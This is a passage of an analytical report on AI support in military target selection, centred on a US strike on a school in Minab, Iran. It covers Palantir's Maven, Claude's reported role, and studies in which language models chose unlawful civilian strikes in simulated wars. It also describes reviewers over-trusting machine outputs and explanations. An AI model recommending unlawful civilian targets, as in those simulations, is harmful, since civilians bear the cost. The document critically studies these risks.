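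In a July letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) expressed concern that the school had been on "lists of verified targets". If the school was officially listed as verified, that evidently did not mean that someone had correctly identified the building from a recent image.

### What officials told Bloomberg about the Pentagon inquiry

Officials directly involved in the inquiry described a series of missed opportunities rather than one disastrous decision. In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. The order left staff less time to finalise the targets, according to Bloomberg's September investigation. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

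In earlier conflicts, staff spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, which included assessing how each one served the operation's aims. Palantir's Maven platform cut much of this work to several minutes. Staff entered the Minab site in Maven with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The wrong label was already in the record, and no account suggests that image-recognition software labelled the school a naval base.

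The officials also said that some Central Command staff relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They did not know why staff expected this. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts offered a partial explanation, saying that users' understanding of what such tools do often comes to differ from the contract's description.

This would be an error of omission, which the aircraft-identification experiments could not measure. Minab is evidence that such errors can occur in a real targeting unit, but it is only one case and relies on officials' descriptions of what their colleagues believed.

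If the targeting system had already issued an alert, the staff who were waiting for one may not have seen it because they used different software. Senior officers could have overridden the alerts in the target-development system, while staff who saw the site only in Maven found nothing unusual about it. If so, the officers' approval kept later reviewers from learning about a doubt they needed to know about. No public account establishes whether the alerts appeared in Maven.

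Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, whose job was to look for civilians, by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team fell from ten to one. ProPublica's report on Hegseth's poll of commanders put the number of such specialists at Central Command at 16, so the two figures may cover different posts. The military later refilled a few positions for the Iran campaign, according to SAN.

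Nobody from a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision not to involve the group in planning. Such reviews had been routine in recent years but were never mandatory. Reviewers map the civilian surroundings of a target, which could have led a specialist to the school's entry in a business directory. But the officials were not sure a review would have raised doubts about the site, and one person could hardly have studied 1,000 targets in a few days.

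### Was the software at fault?

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data in Maven.

In March, former military officials defended the technology more strongly, blaming the analysts who compile target lists over many years (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). They said people missed small changes in satellite images and public information about the school, and that AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake because it can take in much more material. They added that the military mainly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed site that had probably been on a list for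 years.

They seem right about where the wrong classification came from. But Albergotti's article appeared before the reports about staff who expected Maven to catch old intelligence, so it could not cover how the software affected the people using it. The claim that AI would have caught the change is also untested. A program can compare an old image with a new one only if someone supplies the new image and runs the comparison. Albergotti's sources said that human reviewers normally recheck targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can request this kind of computer analysis if something looks wrong. The sources did not know whether anyone had requested it for Minab.

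After the strike, Palantir added a checking tool to Maven. A person familiar with the tool told Bloomberg that it re-examines the intelligence behind a target, looks for facts that would rule the target out and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The same person said it had already caught some anomalies. There are no public figures on how many errors it finds or misses, or how often it raises false alarms. In June the Pentagon also introduced an effort to use AI agents for similar checks, which might include comparing target records with public maps.

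Whether the new tool would have saved the school depends on the data it can search. If it searched only the old record and documents based on that record, it might have found them consistent. With access to the 2019 remark, a recent image or a business directory, it would have had a good chance of saving the school, as would a person with a web browser.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports former officials' view that the systems largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. One of these officials, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said the military uses targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. A system can do that even if its database is full of old records. The responsibility would then lie mainly with the people who set the aim and accepted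 the data.

### The UN finding

Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that the reported facts already showed a violation of the laws of war and not "a blameless mistake", because the military had failed to take all feasible precautions. The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, reached a similar conclusion in September and went further. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. (It made the same finding about a strike the same day on a sports complex in Lamerd, for which Central Command denies responsibility.)

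The mission found that the school was clearly identifiable as a civilian building and found no evidence of military use. In its view, the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, because it did not update the databases or confirm that the building was a military objective. The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, a Reuters report, quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly, which went beyond negligence.

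*UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) says the mission found that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building". Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* explains that the mission found the building was the intended point of impact, so the damage did not come from a missile that missed the base. Neither this nor a finding of recklessness implies that the attackers knew the building was a school.

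That finding is harder to support than the breach of the duty to verify. The alerts could show what commanders knew, if CNN's sources are right that senior officers deliberately overrode them, but the 2019 remark cannot, because it never reached commanders. Even with the alerts as evidence, a court would need to decide whether knowing that a record was old meant knowing of a substantial risk to civilians. If 4% of sites changed use each year, as in the earlier example, about a third would have changed after ten years. That would be a substantial risk in a populated area, though the real rate for Iranian bases is unknown and might be much lower.

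The White House replied that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Neither response addressed how the military had verified the target. National or international prosecutors can use the mission's findings, although the mission is not a court. In November Iran said it had begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries, according to Sputnik.

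### The missing Pentagon report

The Pentagon has apparently not published its report as of early December 2026. An officer from outside Central Command submitted an initial version to the command in April. In May Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to the end". In July Trump said he did not think there could be "a conclusive report", although he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have caused the strike. In September the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing.

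By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage of a damage assessment for the Minab strike, Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In this stage, which almost always follows a notable strike, DIA analysts study all the relevant images and other intelligence. One of Cohen's sources called the omission "damage control" and linked it to the administration's anger over a DIA assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. A US official said instead that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and attributed the delay since April to failures that went back years and involved several layers of the system.

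Secrecy does practical as well as political harm. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had given only a handful of officers access to the investigation's interviews, although the material could have helped commanders still attacking Iran avoid similar mistakes. Other records of the same age may have had the same problem, and without the report, outsiders cannot tell whether anybody has rechecked them.

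### Would a slower review have saved the school?

Minab is a clear case of classification drift, in which a site changed but its record was not updated. The missiles apparently hit the building listed in the file, unlike the bombs that hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, so the error was in classification rather than identification or location. The reported decision to override the alerts made this worse. Its effect was similar to lowering a threshold, because it allowed sites onto the strike list without the fresh check they would normally have needed.

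More time alone might not have helped. The analyst who spotted the school in 2019 was working in peacetime and did not have to get through 1,000 targets a day, and several later reviews did not correct the record either. If the strike had come a month later, the note would still have been in a tool with no link to the database.

A slower review in February might have caught the error if staff had used the time to examine new evidence. CNN's sources attributed the overridden alerts to haste, so with more time commanders might have ordered the rechecks. If each recheck took two hours, including a recent satellite image and a web search, checking 1,000 targets would take 2,000 hours, or one week for 50 analysts. The North Korean update suggests that collecting new images and other intelligence could take much longer. But the image of people playing in the yard had been taken in December, and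 the United States chose when to start the war, so it could have allowed more time for review.

Even the old images may have shown that the site had changed. According to The New York Times, targeting officials used imagery that had not been updated for seven years. If the images dated from 2019, they should have shown the walls and perhaps the playground. CNN's sources described much of the data as more than ten years old, so it would predate most of the changes. Both descriptions could be correct if an old written record accompanied a newer image. In that case, a reviewer with a few more minutes might have seen that the record did not match the image.

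A check, whether fast or slow, could have prevented the strike if it had used recent information, but could have failed if it had relied on the same old file. The surest safeguard would have been to keep any site with an unresolved alert off the first day's list, however long its review took. Removing the school would have had little military effect, because American forces could still have attacked the naval base on the other side of the wall.

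## What do language models add to target selection?

A language model is software that learns from huge amounts of text to produce a fitting reply to the text it receives. It can summarise reports, rank options and write reasons. Its output depends heavily on how the user words the request and which documents they include. If someone had given a model the Minab target record in February, it could easily have drafted a legal case for the strike, arguing that the building was part of a naval base and therefore a military objective. If they had also included the analyst's 2019 remark, the model could probably have flagged that the record was wrong.

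### Prompts instead of thresholds

Developers can check an image-recognition model's confidence scores against pictures whose contents they know. Military Times recounts that in 2021 the US Air Force discovered this way that an experimental targeting program was right only about 25% of the time in real conditions, while its confidence score was 90%. Prose written by a language model has no such score for developers to check.

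A language model also has no fixed list of classes, unlike an image-recognition model. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders could ask Maven, combined with Anthropic's model Claude, for target lists by criteria such as "radar station" or "communications node", ranked by strategic importance. "Radar station" is fairly clear, but "communications node" could mean an army relay or the phone mast that serves a town. An officer who asks for "communications nodes" instead of "communications nodes used by the Revolutionary Guard" may add hundreds of sites to the list without a new order, a retrained model or a lower threshold. An investigator could find the cause only if the force had saved the prompts.

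Language models also process the output of other software. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said they can find patterns over time in thousands of image detections, according to a book on the project cited by CSIS. In the same book, an unnamed official at the agency said language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition, though neither figure measures accuracy.

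### Claude in the Iran campaign

Palantir began to offer Claude on classified networks in late 2024, and Maven's language tools ran on Claude when the war with Iran started. In March 2026 the Washington Post reported that the military had used Maven with Claude to strike 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The News reprinted the story as *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). According to OODA Loop, three people familiar with the system told the Post that Maven was helping to find and prioritise targets.

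Claude's part in this work is much less clear. Defense One (2026) objected that such reports misunderstood Claude's role, because the chatbot is one component of the larger Maven system. The most specific account is the BBC report in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Its sources said staff organised satellite images and drone footage in Maven, then fed the data into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. One source, who had watched a Palantir demonstration, said officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors.

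The evidence that Claude drafts legal justifications is weaker. Military Times states that Claude ranks targets "semi-autonomously" and drafts a legal justification for each strike, but gives no source. The claim may come from the Guardian, which, according to The Decoder, reported that Palantir's system used automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. That description does not name Claude and could fit a simple rule that checks coordinates against the no-strike list.

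A defence official, speaking on background, told MIT Technology Review that staff might give a chatbot a list of possible targets and ask it to rank them, and that humans would then vet the answer. Infotechzy's *Defense official reveals how AI chatbots could be used for targeting decisions* (2026) reposts the story. The official described a possible use, not an established practice. It seems well established that Claude is present in Maven and has been used to analyse intelligence, and it plausibly helped to rank targets. Nobody has shown publicly that it wrote legal justifications or handled the Minab file.

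### The dispute and the current models

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Neither limit would have stopped an officer from asking Claude to rank targets for human approval. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It maintained that the military has its own procedures for deciding how to use the tools it buys, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development.

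The Pentagon responded to the refusal by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. Courts have split over two versions of the designation, but a ruling on 25 September lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*.

Officials and insiders disagree about when Maven stopped using Claude. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" and that its users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC's sources said staff were still using Claude in operations against Iran in late September. On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", and Anthropic declined to comment. On the public record,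 the language models in Maven are now ChatGPT and Grok.

### Is drafting a legal reason the same as legal qualification?

In November 2025, Wolf saw little sign that states used AI for legal qualification. Whether a machine-drafted reason counts as legal qualification of a building or a whole class of buildings depends on what officers have already decided.

Suppose officers have already qualified ammunition depots as targets. If a language model drafts a case that a warehouse holds shells, based on guards, night deliveries and intercepted calls, the draft only applies the officers' decision to one building, which is classification. Now suppose the building is a flour mill that sells a third of its output to the army, and no order mentions mills. A draft case that the mill makes an effective contribution to military action proposes an answer to a legal question that nobody has decided. A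 lawyer who works through the argument and could reject it is still doing the qualifying, but one who only signs has in practice left it to the software.

The documents supplied to a language model could determine how its draft classifies a target. If the prompt includes the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, the model may conclude that an export refinery is a military objective because its revenue sustains the war. It may conclude that the same refinery is civilian if the prompt includes the ICRC's position instead. Whoever chooses the documents therefore influences the target category, perhaps without realising that states disagree about it.

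Individual drafts can also add up to a rule. If lawyers sign 50 drafts about flour mills in a month, mills have become a class of target even though no commander decided that they should be. Staff might then give the model the signed drafts as precedents, which would make the next mill even easier to justify. This classification drift would be hard to spot because every file would contain a legal argument and a signature.

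If Maven evaluates the legal grounds for strikes, Wolf's observation may be out of date. But public descriptions do not show whether the software decides anything new or only checks targets against classes that people have already approved.

### Does a written justification help the reviewer?

A justification is evidence only if the model is less able to write a convincing one for a wrong target than for a real one. Suppose 14 of every 100 proposed targets are civilian, as at the high threshold in the invented population. If the model can write a convincing case for 95% of the real targets and 90% of the civilians, about 13% of the targets with a convincing case are still civilian, so reading the case tells the reviewer almost nothing about whether a target is real.

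The result changes if the draft has to cite recent evidence that is independent of the original proposal. If 80% of the real targets and 10% of the civilians can meet this requirement, only about 2% of those that pass are civilian. However, 17 of the 86 real targets fail and need more work. The improvement comes from the new evidence, so a list of dated documents might help the reviewer as much as a page of fluent argument.

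When a language model ranks a building third on a target list and then explains why, it generates the explanation separately, and the explanation may not describe what produced the ranking. A reviewer who finds the explanation sensible has therefore not necessarily checked the basis for the ranking. A one-page brief can also be accurate in every sentence but omit the one remark in a long file that casts doubt on the target.

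Summaries can still make review easier. In the earlier example, a reviewer had four minutes per target and spent three of them reading the file. A good summary that cut the reading to one minute would triple the time left for checking, provided the unit did not raise the quota in response. In the Israeli experiment with a replica targeting system, explanations reportedly made soldiers more thoughtful, but that does not show what effect a polished legal argument would have. Such an argument probably weakens review when it draws on the same record as the proposal, and helps when it leads the reviewer to documents he or she can open.

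### Tests of models on the law of targeting

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, October 2025) tested whether language models would choose unlawful targets in a simulated air war. Each of three models went through 30 simulations. In each simulation, the same model ran six unnamed countries, which chose three actions a turn for 14 turns from a list of 30 possible actions. Fifteen of these actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use sites such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps. The crisis was the same each time except for its location, which was the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

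| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a civilian strike | 66.7% | About a third | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Assumed deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Assumed deaths per strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

The last two rows cover only civilian and dual-use strikes. Drinkall assigned each type of target a number of civilian deaths based on three real attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. For all three models, the average rose as the crisis went on. The choice of model clearly affected civilian strikes, but location had no detectable effect on them. Location did affect some dual-use strikes, with Gemini choosing 82% more of them in the Middle East than in the South China Sea.

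Six countries each took three actions in each of 14 turns, for a total of 252, so even Llama used only about 1.4% of them on civilian sites. Drinkall also warns that the menu may have encouraged aggression because half its options were strikes, and there was no human comparison group. For target categories, the main limitation is that the menu labelled every site correctly. A model that never attacks a site labelled "hospital" might still recommend attacking a hospital that is listed as a barracks in the target record.

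These scores are mostly of historical interest because all three models are old. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, gave nine models 136 anonymised scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with legal problems such as human shields and military objectives next to protected buildings. The best closed models largely complied with the law. Small models of the kind that could run on a device at the front had violation rates approaching 70%. Models did better when they had to write out their reasoning first, and much worse when the researchers removed information from the scenario. The last result is worrying for old target records, which may not show that the soldiers have left.

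A model can also comply with the law in a scenario without reasoning well about it. In the neighbouring field of human rights law, *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports overall accuracy of only 34% to 58%, although its August test was a pilot.

No published test appears to cover the versions of ChatGPT and Grok in Maven, which may do considerably better than the models Drinkall tested. Michael said users liked ChatGPT more than Claude and found Grok faster. If models still differ as much as the ones Drinkall tested, replacing Claude could have changed which targets came first on a list, even with the same prompts, data and orders.

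### Reading what the staff cannot

The best argument for language models is that staff already leave much of their intelligence unread. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that the command had too few analysts to process what it collected, and he supports using AI in target selection. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it, according to CSIS. An official at the US military's transport command said one tool in Maven summarised the previous day's movements in about 15 seconds, work that used to take four or five people hours (The Vanguard USA, *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*).

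The same capacity could help check old target records. If 10,000 records each have 30 pages of supporting documents, an analyst reading 40 pages an hour would need 7,500 hours, or about four working years, to read them all. A language model could compare the records with newer reports, business listings and analysts' comments much faster, and pick out entries where one document lists a building as a barracks and another mentions pupils. The tool that Palantir added to Maven after Minab reportedly does something similar.

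Mistakes also do less harm in this task than in drafting justifications. Suppose 30 of 1,000 records are wrong, and the model flags 24 of them along with 100 correct ones. If analysts spend two hours on each flagged record, they find most of the errors in 248 hours, compared with 2,000 hours to check every record. A false alarm takes up two hours of an analyst's time, while a convincing justification for a wrong target can lead to deaths. But the other six wrong records are among the 876 unflagged ones, which staff may be less likely to recheck if they believe the software has already done so.

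## Has AI support made strikes more accurate?

AI has made targeting much faster, but nobody has shown publicly that it has made strikes more accurate or reduced harm to civilians. Katrina Manson, who wrote a 2026 book on Project Maven, says in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that the project's backers hoped it would do both.

"More accurate" can mean that the software recognises objects correctly more often, that the whole targeting process picks lawful targets more often, or that attacks harm fewer civilians in total. Improving one does not necessarily improve the others. For example, a force that attacks only lawful targets can still kill many bystanders.

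The number of wrong strikes depends on how many attacks a force makes as well as its error rate. Suppose a force without software attacks 100 targets a month, and 20 of them are civilian, an error rate of 20%. With software, the error rate halves to 10%, but the force attacks 400 targets a month, so the number of wrong strikes doubles to 40. Halving the error rate reduces wrong strikes only if the number of strikes less than doubles.

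### Recognising objects

The best-known figures for Maven's image recognition are still the ones Bloomberg reported in 2024, about 60% accuracy for Maven and 84% for human analysts. Military Times presents the 60% as Maven's overall accuracy, but the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, says it applies to recognising tanks in good weather. If so, the figure is little evidence of how well Maven recognised lorries or people.

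The first generation of models did worse, scoring below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and at times below 10%, according to Manson's book, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than they had against Afghanistan's dusty ground.

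Retraining the models helped. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Manson says that after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American staff collected new satellite images and had contractors retrain the models overnight. She told Democracy Now! that the Americans became far better than the Ukrainians at finding Russian mobile missile launchers. In one case, Ukrainian forces learned of a target the Americans had identified as a launcher and hit it 18 minutes later.

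No newer comparison between Maven and human analysts appears to be public. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has produced Maven's vision models, lists improving accuracy to "meet or exceed human" performance among Maven's objectives but gives no figures. In March 2026 Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of all targets because they are camouflaged. His estimate was for drones on the Ukrainian front and may not apply to Maven. Maven probably does better than 60% now because vision models have improved so much since 2024, but how much better is unknown.

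Software that is less accurate than people can still help them. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, describes an early raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. If analysts find 84% of tanks, software finds 60%, and their misses are unrelated, together they find about 94%. But their false alarms also add up, and Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's detections at that stage were wrong, so somebody had to sort them.

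### A correct detection at Barisha

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation that The Intercept also published as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes an American attack in Syria in October 2019. Its account of Maven's role draws on Manson's book. A farm labourer named Barakat was travelling home from an olive press with two friends, about 300 metres from where American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed both of Barakat's friends and blew off his right arm. The military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

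If this account is right, Maven correctly identified the object as a vehicle, and an engineer scoring the model would count the detection as a success. But no one could tell from the detection whether the three men inside were fighters. Without Maven, they might have driven past unnoticed.

Early models were little help with that second question. Manson told Democracy Now! that the aim had been to tell men, women and children apart, but that Microsoft, one of the contractors, found such fine categories too difficult and settled for "people" and "vehicles". It is unclear which model was used at Barisha.

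### Twenty people instead of 2,000

There is much better evidence on speed than on accuracy. With Maven, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date this to 2022, while CSIS places it in the corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024. The corps' first test of the system, in August 2020, did not go especially well.

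The 2003 cell was the benchmark because many people consider it the most efficient in American military history. Public accounts of the comparison do not report how many targets either team got wrong.

Officials also tend to measure success by speed. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the NGA's director, said in a May 2025 speech that nothing in targeting is more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants. But he said the best measure of a year's work is "how quickly you're running inference", meaning how fast the models process new data (Whitworth, 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). He reported that the models' delay had improved by 80% in a year, which doesn't show whether they became more accurate.

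Whitworth also described an Army goal for units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour on which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared the work, each would have 72 seconds per target. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in a Bloomberg interview replayed by Democracy Now! that one person had done the planning for about 2,000 targets in two weeks of the Iran war, whereas 50 to 100 people had needed six months for half as many in the 2003 Iraq war. If the Iran planner worked 40 hours a week, that would leave less than two and a half minutes per target. Palantir sells the system, and the planner presumably relied on files that other people had prepared.

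According to CSIS, American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran, ten times as many as had been possible before the Maven Smart System. At ten times the pace, the share of wrong targets would have to fall by 90% to keep the daily number of wrong strikes the same.

No one appears to have published error rates for the same targeting work done with and without AI support. Lavender's reported error rate is about one in ten, but there is no comparable figure for Israeli analysts working alone. The school in Minab was wrongly labelled before staff entered it in Maven. A military could test whether the software improves accuracy by giving two teams identical files on sites whose true use it knows, letting only one team use the software, and counting the civilian sites each team approves as targets.

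### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's investigation is the main public attempt to compare actual harm before and after AI arrived. According to Manson, Maven reached an American base in December 2017 in Somalia, where US forces had been fighting the armed group al-Shabaab for years. Airwars' records cover alleged American strikes in the two years on either side of that date. The first three rows of the table give Airwars' figures as Bot Mutiny reports them, and the last row is derived from those figures.

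| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths is due to the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 are due to the rise in deaths per strike.

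The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153). Chance could explain this rise, because with so few strikes, a gap this large would appear fairly often even if the underlying risk had not changed.

Shortly before Maven arrived, however, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened the "near certainty" rules for strikes there. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Looser rules could increase both the number of strikes and the harm from each one, even without the software. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation, backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, of 884 air operations by the United States and its coalition partners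 in four countries. The investigation linked civilian harm to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm commanders may accept.

The two years before Maven don't give a clean baseline either. The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About* cites a report that the Obama administration widened its authority in 2016 to allow strikes in defence of African troops. Strikes in that period therefore took place under at least two sets of rules, and some came after Trump's change.

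Some of the later strikes may have had no help from Maven. Kraus recounts that special operations troops in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. They began using it for some tasks only later, with a contractor's help. The comparison therefore cannot show that Maven caused more civilian deaths or rule out that Maven prevented some. Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

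The military's own figures are a poor substitute for Airwars' count. After a strike near the town of El Buur in April 2018, US Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child, and called this its first confirmed case of civilian casualties in Somalia (The Intercept, 2019). *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the command stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025. It had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by 3 December, but without those estimates, official data cannot be used to repeat the comparison for current software.

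### The missing record at al-Qaim

A better study would compare strikes that used AI with strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same months, but the US military may not know which of its strikes used AI.

On 2 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a deadly drone attack on a US base in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. The strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim. The military accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, suggested that no military had previously acknowledged killing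 a civilian in such a strike.

Central Command first told the investigators that its inquiry had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". It then said it had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. It also said it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or the estimate of civilian harm, according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026). Dorsey, the legal scholar, told the newspaper that "no way of knowing" implied the military keeps no record of its targeting assessments and cannot trace the intelligence behind a target.

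If military files don't record when AI was used, an inquiry that finds no sign of AI in them is little evidence that AI wasn't used. Airwars, which has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm, says they have not examined the technology used to choose targets.

Al-Rawi's death may not have involved a wrong classification. Tawfeeq reports in *‘We hold the US responsible,’ says brother of Iraqi student killed* that in 2024 his family believed that weapons a militia had stored in three nearby houses exploded after the strikes. His brother later told Airwars that a strike on a parked car a few metres away had killed Al-Rawi. If the earlier account is correct, the force may have attacked a lawful target and killed a bystander, which even perfect recognition might not have prevented.

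Without records of which strikes used AI, the same totals can support opposite conclusions. About 31 of the 153 later strikes in Somalia reportedly harmed civilians. If Maven contributed to 75 of the 153 and five of those 75 harmed civilians, the rate would be 7% with Maven and 33% without it, which would suggest that Maven reduced civilian harm. If 20 of the 75 harmed civilians, the rates would be 27% and 14%, which would suggest that Maven increased it. Even with complete records, researchers would have to account for whether commanders used Maven for harder targets.

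The known cases are also an unreliable sample. Maven's part in the Barisha strike became public seven years later because of one journalist's book, and many of the success stories come from people who built or used the system. Records of recent strikes may be better. Airwars reports that by mid-2025 the NGA had created a standard disclosure for intelligence products generated with AI. It is not publicly known whether that disclosure stays with a target until the strike report.

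### The argument that AI protects civilians

Advocates of AI support point to mistakes that people have made without it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 2015 American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, both of which happened despite large staffs and rigorous procedures. Software doesn't get tired and can process more information than people can. Even imperfect software could save lives if it made the staff using it less likely to repeat such mistakes.

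One member of the Maven team wrote that the ten civilians killed by an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if resistance at Google, an early contractor, had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. This is possible, but investigators blamed confirmation bias, and an AI that drew a box labelled "vehicle" on the video would not have corrected that. A model that could reliably tell a child from an adult might have given the crew a reason to stop.

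Another team member, who had witnessed an American attack on friendly forces in 2011, told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". In the tests reported in 2024, the machine did worse than humans on tanks. A Google engineer who opposed the project complained that people who say AI will save lives "don't really specify how". Kraus replies that software can quickly spot civilians and warning signs that people miss, but says the overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear, partly because efficient targeting may encourage more strikes.

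The most convincing argument that AI support can make strikes more accurate is that it frees staff time for checking targets. Suppose a team has 2,000 hours a week and spends 18 hours collecting data on each target and two hours checking whether the site is civilian. It can handle 100 targets. If software cuts the data collection to one hour, the team can keep to 100 targets and check each one for 19 hours, or keep the two-hour check and handle 667 targets. The first choice should reduce wrong strikes, while the second would probably multiply them. The reported pace of attacks in Gaza and Iran suggests that commanders used much of the extra capacity to attack more targets. Manson warns that a force that uses AI only for speed and scale may cause more casualties.

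Few measurements support the advocates. The missile launchers in Ukraine and the person in the bushes show that software can find things people miss, but not that it spares civilians. The tool that Palantir added to Maven after Minab offers more relevant evidence, since it has reportedly caught some anomalies in target files. When Airwars and The Intercept asked Palantir about their findings, a spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the reply quoted in Bot Mutiny contains no figures. No force appears to have published the most direct evidence, which would be a count of attacks that staff cancelled because the software had detected a civilian or a protected building.

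## What can keep target categories accurate and within the law?

To reduce wrong strikes, a force has to know which part of its targeting process causes them. Rechecking old records might have saved the school in Minab, but it would not correct training data that labels civil defence workers as fighters. The table lists the main safeguards and the kinds of classification drift they address.

| Source of drift | Safeguard | Main cost | Public evidence |
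|---|---|---|---|
| Rule or training label | Written, dated definition | Slower rule changes, relabelled data | None |
| Threshold | Measured error rate, named authority for changes | Missed fighters | Israeli staff reportedly sampled Lavender's selections; none on who should approve changes |
| Data or population | New measurement after each major change | Analysts' time, pauses in use | US Army tests found that Maven's accuracy fell in bad weather |
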